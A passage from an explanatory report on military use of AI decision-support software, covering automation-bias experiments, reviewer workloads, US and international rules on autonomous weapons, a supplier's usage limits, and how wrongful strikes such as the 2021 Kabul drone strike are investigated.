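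These rates count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a high rate is not necessarily a fault. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which people could check the program's advice against the picture.

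| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with a program's advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so the cadets' greater skill at the task does not fully explain it. Kahn and colleagues think military training and teaching about AI may be the reason, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the idea that teaching about AI helped, because knowledge of AI made no detectable difference once they separated cadets from the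 public. The public also took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

The last row of the table is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received a program's advice in 44% of them, which makes about 519 rounds with advice, close to the 516 they report. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer was right and the advice agreed with it, so the cadet had nothing to change.

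The same counting makes automation bias look rarer than it was, because it treats participants as having resisted wrong advice even when that advice matched their own wrong first answer. If half the advice was wrong and first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer in about 199 of the cadets' rounds and 414 of the public's. The cadets gave up their correct answer in 20 of those rounds (about 10%), and the public in 143 (about 35%).

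On the same assumptions, sound advice contradicted a wrong answer in about 59 of the cadets' rounds and 382 of the public's. The cadets kept their wrong answer in about 30 of those rounds (51%), and the public in about 304 (80%). Both groups would still have refused sound advice more often than they followed bad advice, as Kahn and colleagues found. But the cadets would have refused sound advice less often than the public, whereas the published rates for the two groups are almost equal.

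Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission. In rounds without advice, participants had no chance to revise their answers.

### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest rates of deference. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each picture marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot, either in the room or on a screen, agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and had the robot introduce itself as fallible.

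| | University sample | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The rates of change cover all first answers, right and wrong. If the university sample's first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed, people changed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They were less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", so the thought of killing made them more cautious.

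A likely reason for the gap between this result and the cadets' 10% is that the cadets could look at the aircraft again, whereas Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol that had vanished. Before hearing from the robot, Holbrook's participants rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100 on average. An officer who receives a name and a score but cannot inspect the phone records behind them is in much the same position as those participants.

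Advice can also influence judgements that have no correct answer, such as how many civilian deaths to accept. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After written advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, in almost the same proportion for the robot (20 of 41) as for the human (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. No group answered twice without advice, so some of the changes may reflect second thoughts. But the result suggests that a recommendation attached to a casualty estimate could affect an officer's view of what is proportionate.

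### Students, volunteers and strike teams

Horowitz and Kahn defend testing the public on the grounds that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect those personnel to do it differently from the public. The cadets' results weaken that argument. But cadets are also imperfect stand-ins for a strike team, because they were students who answered a survey of about 12 minutes for a tiny amount of course credit. Holbrook and colleagues state that their own task does not resemble military procedure and recommend testing people with relevant expertise.

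Unlike the volunteers, real reviewers know the region, work in teams and may watch a target for days. But they also face pressures that no survey reproduces, including fatigue, a commander waiting for an answer, and months of work that has led everyone to expect a militant in the truck. Experience alone does not prevent errors, as when reviewers miscounted the passengers near El Buur.

The experiments may understate the danger in one respect. Their advisers were wrong about half the time, whereas software in service would presumably be right much more often. A reviewer who has seen 200 good recommendations has less reason to look hard at the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

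The closest evidence for detention comes from passport offices. In 2015 David White and colleagues tested how well people detect identity fraud with face-recognition software. The software offered a list of similar faces, and the user had to decide whether one of them was the applicant. Student volunteers made errors in more than half the cases involving adults, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist face examiners did 20 percentage points better. Soldiers who check a match at a roadside probably resemble the passport officers more than the examiners.

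### What reviewers let through

Suppose software nominates 100 people and 10 of the nominations are wrong, the error rate reported for Lavender. Armed forces do not publish how many errors their reviewers catch, so assume a reviewer catches 30%. He stops three wrong nominations and misses seven. If he approves all 90 sound ones, 7 of the 97 people on the approved list are there by mistake, and his review has lowered the error rate only from 10% to 7.2%.

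A second reviewer who catches 30% of the remaining seven errors would leave about five, but only if the two reviewers miss errors independently. If they look at the same screen, the errors that passed the first check will mostly be ones that can't be seen there, such as a phone linked to the wrong brother, and the second reviewer may catch none of them. Even with fully independent reviewers, it would take seven in a row to bring the expected number of errors below one. A single reviewer with better evidence who caught 90% of the original ten errors would leave one.

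Reviewers can also reject people who belong on the list. If the first reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the correct nominations, he turns down nine militants along with the three innocent people he was right to reject. His superiors would see 12 rejections in 100 and might conclude that he had caught every error, although seven innocent people would still be on the list for a strike or an arrest.

### A thousand decisions an hour

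The time for each review depends on how many decisions the staff must make. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives two figures that suggest the possible workload, drawing on interviews and an observed exercise to study how the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. The corps' targeting cell had roughly 20 people. Army leaders "hope" that units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. The second figure is a vision for firing units, so assigning all 1,000 decisions to those 20 people is an illustration, not the army's plan.

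Twenty people handling 1,000 decisions in an hour have an average of 72 seconds of staff time for each. The time available for review depends on how they divide the work.

| Who looks at each decision | Time each person has |
|---|---|
| One of the 20 staff | 72 seconds |
| Two of the 20 staff | 36 seconds |
| One of five staff assigned to review | 18 seconds |
| The same approving officer every time | 3.6 seconds |

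The third figure is close to the 20 seconds officers reportedly spent on each person Lavender marked. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such brief reviews were probably wrong, citing a later Washington Post investigation.

It is doubtful whether any unit has reached 1,000 decisions an hour. In 2024 Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* called that rate the "ultimate goal", and C4ISRNET reported that an officer said one pass at a target took less than a minute. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, wrote during the 2026 Iran war that the goal had "seemingly" been met. It relied on a remark by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, that AI tools could turn processes that had taken hours or days into seconds. Cooper did not say how many decisions were made, so his remark does not confirm the claim.

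CENTCOM said its forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of that war, an average of about 42 an hour. That figure does not directly measure the decision rate either, because planners had probably chosen many of the targets in advance and the total leaves out targets they dismissed.

A planned strike on one militant leader is far less rushed, since analysts may study him for weeks. The arithmetic is more relevant to long lists of suspects and to checkpoints. In the earlier example of a 100,000-name watchlist, face-recognition software produced about 950 false matches a day. One officer working a 12-hour shift would have 45 seconds to clear each one, with no time for the correct matches.

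### Conditions for a real review

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements for an overseer, taken from earlier work: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over his own state (so he is not exhausted or drunk), and the motivation to do the job properly. An approval button gives him at most the power to intervene. Turning these requirements into working rules for strikes and detentions means relying heavily on evidence from other fields.

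Some evidence on how time limits affect reviewers comes from exam grading. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that a program had graded, about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating, though that was their impression rather than a count of the mistakes they missed. In Horowitz and Kahn's test, people switched their answers more often in harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

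The evidence for giving reviewers access to the raw data is stronger. The contrast between the cadets and Holbrook's volunteers suggests that it helps, although the two groups did different tasks. Kahn and colleagues also cite Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of research on human-AI collaboration, which found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify the output for themselves, and that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that Maven's detection had become worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. However, a general decline is easier to notice than one wrong name.

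Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. But their own participants had already chosen an answer before the robot disagreed, and most still deferred to it. Forming an opinion first is of limited use when people have nothing to check it against.

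The evidence must also be independent of the machine. This condition rests mainly on the earlier calculation about two signals from one phone, though the cadets' picture of the aircraft was also independent of their adviser. For a strike, a suitable check might be a recognised voice or a source who knows the man. For a detention, it might be a fingerprint, or an interview before transfer to prison rather than after.

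Training on known errors has been most useful in industrial settings. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. A lecture on automation bias may not have the same effect. A targeting course could show students old cases, including some in which the software linked a phone to the wrong person, and tell them afterwards which links were wrong.

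There is little experimental evidence on how the power to refuse without penalty affects reviewers' decisions. The volunteers in these studies could reject advice without penalty, so the results do not show how people behave when refusing might damage their careers. Xinjiang's officials risked punishment for clearing a suspect, and an Israeli officer whose commander wants 100 arrests a month also has a reason to approve doubtful names. Protection would have to cover reasonable refusals that turn out to be wrong, because reviewers cannot be sure in advance which refusals are right.

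Finally, someone has to measure how often reviewers disagree with the software and who is right. Research on civilian courts shows that this is possible. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky found that judges often overruled risk scores that favoured release and gradually returned to their earlier habits. She could measure this because the courts recorded both the scores and the decisions. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cannot determine whether its 2024 strikes in Iraq involved AI, so it could not do the same for those strikes.

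A disagreement rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a low one may mean either excellent software or inattentive reviewers. Airports deal with this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording how many the screeners find. A military could do the same with nominations known to be wrong. If reviewers stopped 6 out of 20, their estimated catch rate would be 30%. Such tests would be safest in exercises, where a planted target that passes review cannot lead to an attack.

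### Software as a check on people

Commanders and their staffs made terrible targeting mistakes before they had this software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. At Kunduz, the aircrew sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters about a minute before firing. The headquarters had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match, the American commander in Afghanistan said that November. A simple program could have compared the two locations in time. The 2026 War on the Rocks commentary *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that governments should also use the technology that speeds up targeting to improve oversight.

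Software checks are a promising way to catch outdated target data. A preliminary American investigation, reported by the New York Times, attributed the strike on the school in Minab to old intelligence, according to Vision of Humanity. The school had been separate from a neighbouring military base since 2016, had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Software could compare each target file with outside information, flagging any file that is older than the latest change in the imagery or whose coordinates match a school on a public map. It is unconfirmed whether Maven played any part in the strike.

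An invented example shows when such a tool would help. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target files are out of date, and analysts working without software would find half of them. The software flags 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the 980 current files. Analysts then have 65 flagged files to check, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. The software would be far too inaccurate for choosing targets, but here a false alarm takes up only some of an analyst's time. The table assumes that analysts judge every flagged file correctly.

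| Method | Outdated files missed |
|---|---|
| Analysts check every file without software | 10 |
| Software finds 16; analysts also check unflagged files as before | 2 |
| Software finds 16; analysts check only flagged files | 4 |
| Software finds 8; analysts check only flagged files | 12 |

In the last case the software makes matters worse, even though each correct flag removes a real error. The analysts make an error of omission by treating an unflagged file as one that someone has checked. The software might perform this badly in a country where it has few recent images. To find out, the analysts could keep checking a random sample of unflagged files by hand and record how many are out of date.

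## Rules on autonomy and target recommendations

An army could adopt checks like these voluntarily, but few rules require it to. Governments wrote most of their rules on military autonomy for weapons that choose their own targets. The software in most counter-terrorism operations instead recommends a target or suspect to a person, so these rules often apply to it only partly or not at all.

### What the American directive covers

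The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, whether or not they are lethal. Because it is an internal policy, the department's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress.

A weapon system is autonomous under the directive if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it, as with a Patriot battery in automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot.

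A specific target group must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. By this logic, a drone sent to attack any armed men it finds loading a truck would be an autonomous weapon, because the operator has described a class and the drone selects the individual targets. If the software shows an operator four such men and he approves the attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous, no matter how little he knows about them.

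Commanders and operators of either type of weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States called it a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. That flexibility is reasonable for a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile, but it gives officials little guidance on a planned killing, when they may have weeks to check the evidence.

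The requirement also covers only what a weapon's design allows. An officer with a clear display and a full file could approve a strike after 20 seconds, and the design would still meet the requirement. The directive separately requires officers to use the weapon "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, but it sets no minimum time or evidence for the decision.

The directive is also meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a man whose file wrongly describes him as a bomb-maker, and the missile hits him. The weapon has arguably done what the commander intended, so the directive's safeguards against weapon failure would not catch the mistake.

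### The senior review

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for the risk to people who are not targets, and keeps attacks within the intended time and area. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must stop or prompt the operator for input. Before the weapon is fielded, the officials also need realistic test results, a completed legal review and a plan to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings or data. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets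 requires a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the full review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming attacks, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force such as jamming. The exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only when the targets are objects, so a gun that fired automatically at people approaching a base would need the full review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

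Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through one. After the 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to identify any weapon that had been or would be reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study, then ran the Pentagon office that handled the revision. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

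### Unarmed drones and recommended targets

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, even fully autonomous ones, and any system that is not a weapon system. An unarmed drone could therefore autonomously select a person to follow for a week without coming under the directive. The exclusion makes sense for a policy on weapon safety, since the drone cannot shoot anyone, but its video may still determine whom another aircraft attacks.

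The table applies the 2023 text to the kinds of system described so far.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone that chooses whom to follow | No | No |
| Program that flags people for arrest | No | No |
| Program that recommends people for a strike | Arguable | No, if a person selects each target |
| Armed drone whose crew selects each target | Yes | No |
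| Patriot battery in automatic mode, defending a base | Yes | No |
| Armed drone that attacks people who match a profile | Yes | Yes |

Whether the directive applies to a program that recommends people for a strike depends on what counts as a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary includes the equipment, services and personnel that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that this covers software that an armed drone needs in order to have a target. Another could argue that a list of suspects belongs to no particular weapon, since it may lead to an airstrike, a raid or more surveillance. Under the broader reading, the software would have to meet the directive's standards for testing and for clear displays, but it would not need senior review as long as an operator selected each target.

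*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, criticises officials for applying the definition mainly to drones and munitions. It proposes extending the definition to software that commands weapons, because the decision to strike is moving to that software. This would cover a program that sent drones to attack targets without anyone's approval. But the proposed definition still requires the system to act without further human intervention, so it would not cover a program like Lavender, whose recommendations officers approved. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update.

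Widening the definition of autonomy would do little to regulate target recommendations. A useful rule would limit their error rate and specify what evidence the reviewer must see, including evidence that the software did not produce.

Officials at the US Department of Homeland Security may not arrest or search someone based solely on the output of artificial intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. A revision of the department's policy lets its chief AI officer waive even its prohibitions, if other law and government policy allow it. The rule does not bind soldiers at a checkpoint abroad. The word "solely" also leaves a wide loophole, because an officer who glances at a face match and agrees with it could claim to have used his own judgement.

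### The changes of 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt artificial intelligence faster, while keeping commanders accountable and making sure the systems are reliable and controllable. It also requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that.

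The deadline was 3 September. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update to the directive's 2023 text, though it may have revised the directive without releasing the new version.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed revision could endanger civilians and American troops. Among other questions, he asked how the new text would deal with targets recommended by AI-enabled decision support systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He requested answers by 26 June.

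NSPM-11 also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on artificial intelligence and its accompanying guidance. That guidance addressed decision support more directly than Directive 3000.09 does. It barred agencies from using software to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. It also required extra safeguards for software that labels someone a known or suspected terrorist, if the label could affect that person's safety or liberty. NSPM-11 ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, but it is unclear whether the replacement keeps these protections.

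In April, before the memorandum, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which describes how the American armed forces choose what to attack. The doctrine is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed it and reported its contents in an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter describes an expected move from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

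The doctrine also warns commanders against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and describes the moral and legal problems as serious. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. It suggests that software could corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms, though this would help only if the data were independent.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But the official did not define "critical operational decisions". A Patriot battery that fires automatically fits the official's description only if the critical decision is switching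 on the automatic mode, or if the Pentagon does not class the battery's software as AI.

In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level" and said the military still developed targets mainly through human-led work. *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, also reports that planners of the strike on the school in Minab used an AI targeting system. The article does not establish what the system contributed, and the Pentagon has not released its findings.

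The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the military's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The office that teaches the responsible AI principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

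The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin work by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army has ordered faster fielding of autonomous systems for reconnaissance, surveillance and finding targets. If those systems carry no weapons, the 2023 directive will not apply to them.

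### A supplier's limits

Companies can also restrict how armed forces use their software. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, supplied them for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran. The company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons, which it considered too unreliable, or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. In early 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts contractors' use of the company's products.

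Anthropic sued, and the courts gave conflicting interim rulings. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against the company, finding that the government had probably punished it for criticising the Pentagon in public. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. In November the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic and using models from Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

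The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected officials, not a company, should decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic could reply that a supplier knows its product's weaknesses and need not sell it for a use it considers unsafe. The company's limit on weapons was also narrow, since it did not stop the Pentagon from using the models to help choose targets that a person then approved.

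NSPM-11 may discourage other suppliers from setting limits on government use. It orders agencies to make sure no company can disable or alter an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want such limits. That reading goes somewhat beyond the text, since a contract clause that bans a use does not let the supplier switch the system off. But companies may act on the broader reading to protect their contracts.

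### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol of 1977 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

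Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision support systems. On a narrow reading, a program that ranks suspects is closer to a map or a radio than to a weapon, because it injures nobody. Reviewing every database that an officer consults before an attack would also be an enormous workload for states.

On a broader reading, "means or method of warfare" must cover more than weapons, or the drafters would not have added the words. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar, argues that the Article 36 duty can extend to decision support systems that influence offensive operations. Her view is persuasive for a program that nominates people for attack, because such a program changes how a state fights. It is harder to apply to a general translation program, even though a bad translation could also lead to a strike.

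A legal review would not achieve much if the lawyers asked only whether the program was illegal in itself. They would probably approve it, because an army could lawfully use a list of suspects to decide whom to watch. The lawyers would do more good by setting conditions, such as a minimum score or a ban on using the program where nobody has tested it. The army would also have to repeat the review when the program changed or officers broadened the definition of a militant, as they reportedly did with Lavender.

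Software that selects people for detention is even less likely to count as a means or method of warfare, but a state could still voluntarily review it against the rules on arbitrary detention.

Under recent American policy, how much review counter-drone equipment receives can depend on whether it is classed as a weapon. In September 2026 Hegseth told officials to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will avoid extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The policy does not cover counter-terrorism sensors in general. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer familiar to lawyers, but probably not a program whose errors vary between countries.

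### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

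The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

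About 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Campaigners accused Russia in particular of obstruction. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes one of them, Beatrice Fihn, calling the result "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

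The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It pointed out that in a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations. The Assembly can act by majority vote, so no single state could block talks there.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" over the use of force. It has proposed negotiating the treaty outside the consensus-based forum, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A treaty made that way might not include the countries developing most autonomous weapons.

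The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapons review, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. The group wants to ban weapons whose "target profiles", the patterns of sensor data that cause them to fire, represent people. A signature strike also treats people as matches to a pattern. But the proposed ban would not apply if an officer approves the strike, because the match alone does not release the weapon.

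Governments that think existing law is enough argue that it prohibits indiscriminate attacks, whatever technology an army uses, and that commanders are responsible for the weapons they choose. They add that a broad ban could block systems that hit targets more precisely and harm fewer civilians. In 2021 the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead of a treaty.

Their argument is stronger for target recommendations than for fully autonomous weapons. The duties to verify a target and take precautions already apply to an officer who receives a name from a program, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might add nothing to them. But those duties are too general to establish how much checking is enough, and outsiders rarely learn how much the officer did. A non-binding political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 goes a little further. It covers military AI generally,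 including decision support, and recommends that states train users to resist automation bias.

Other UN discussions are broader. The General Assembly arranged informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 on artificial intelligence in the military domain, including decision support, but these were not meant to negotiate rules. The Assembly's Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy was also due for review in 2026. The resolution from its 2014 review urged states to ensure that their use of remotely piloted aircraft complied with international law. It restated existing duties and set no standard for software used in strikes or arrests.

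### National security exclusions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has detailed rules on human oversight, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does apply to police work, including counter-terrorism investigations. Whether the Act covers a program therefore depends on who uses it and why.

For example, the Act bans using profiling alone to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime. A police force would probably break this rule if it scored travellers' risk of committing a terrorist attack from their profiles alone. The Act would not apply to an intelligence service running the same program purely for national security. If the service then gave the scores to the police to use in arrests, that use could bring the program under the Act.

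The Act also has a rule on remote face recognition that would have been useful at the checkpoints described earlier. For high-risk systems, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can remove this requirement for police and border officers by treating it as disproportionate. The rule does not apply to soldiers using the software exclusively for military purposes.

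The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on artificial intelligence for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defence. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international human rights law.

These exclusions leave a detainee's other rights in place. A man held after a false face match could still challenge his detention under the European Convention on Human Rights, if the Convention applied where soldiers held him. But he could not use the AI Act to demand an explanation of the software's part in the decision, and the army would have no duty under the Act to keep the logs that might show how the mistake happened.

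## How wrongful strikes are investigated

When a strike may have killed the wrong people, the military that carried it out is usually the first to investigate. The most detailed published procedure is the US Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023). The basic inquiry, called a civilian harm assessment, is meant to establish whether an operation killed or injured civilians and why, not whether anyone broke the law.

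### The steps of an assessment

A report of harm can come from the unit that fired, another government agency, a journalist, an aid group or a relative who fills in a web form. Each regional command is supposed to have a cell of specialists to collect these reports. The specialists need a date, a time and a place, a sign that someone was hurt or something damaged, and some reason to think American forces were responsible. If any of this is missing, they should ask the sender for it where practical.

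Reviewers first compare a report of civilian harm with other reports and with the command's records of its own operations. They have to search a wide enough area and period, since a villager may give the nearest town as the location or misremember the hour. If they find no American operation that matches the report, they can recommend closing the case, so a gap in the command's records could end the inquiry into a real death.

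If the case continues, staff must consider all reasonably available information. They should look for intelligence reports, social media posts and witnesses to interview, but only as far as is reasonably practicable, so an assessment can comply even if nobody interviewed a witness. People directly involved in the strike may not carry out the review or the assessment. But the regional commander or an appointee approves the result, so the command that conducted the strike also makes the final decision on the findings.

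The instruction sets the standard of proof at "more likely than not". The standard is met if there is reason to believe that an American operation hurt civilians, and the other information doesn't give greater reason to believe that it did not. Evenly balanced evidence is therefore enough for a finding of harm, although it would defeat the claim in an ordinary civil trial. Staff can reach a finding without imagery, and can give a range if they cannot settle on a number of dead.

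After a finding of harm, the commander decides whether to acknowledge the deaths, express condolences, pay the family or offer medical care. The instruction does not require any of these or give the family a right to them. The assessment should also recommend changes to prevent a repeat. Discipline is handled separately. If staff have credible information about a possible violation of the law of war, they report it up the chain of command. If they have credible information about a possible crime, they suspend the assessment, preserve the evidence and notify military criminal investigators. A commander can also order a formal investigation of possible misconduct.

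Investigators can reopen a case when new information emerges. The *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report* records that a new investigation of the 2018 strike near El Buur found that the strike had probably killed a third civilian.

The instruction excludes detention operations. If troops hold a man for three months because of a false face match, he has to rely on the review boards and courts described earlier. They can order his release, but the instruction doesn't require anyone to find out whether the same watchlist has led to other wrongful detentions.

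### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from the Islamic State's Afghan branch killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the US evacuation. Three days later, the US military was looking for a second attacker. It had intelligence that he would use a white Toyota Corolla and that the group was using a particular compound in the city. The Corolla is one of the most common cars in Kabul, so the make and colour alone were almost worthless as evidence.

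That morning, drone crews saw a white Corolla at a place they associated with the group and followed it for about eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. The table compares the military's interpretation of his day with a reconstruction that the New York Times published on 10 September.

| What the drones showed | How the military read it | What the newspaper found |
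|---|---|---|
| A morning stop at a house | A visit to an Islamic State safe house | Ahmadi collected a laptop from his manager's home |
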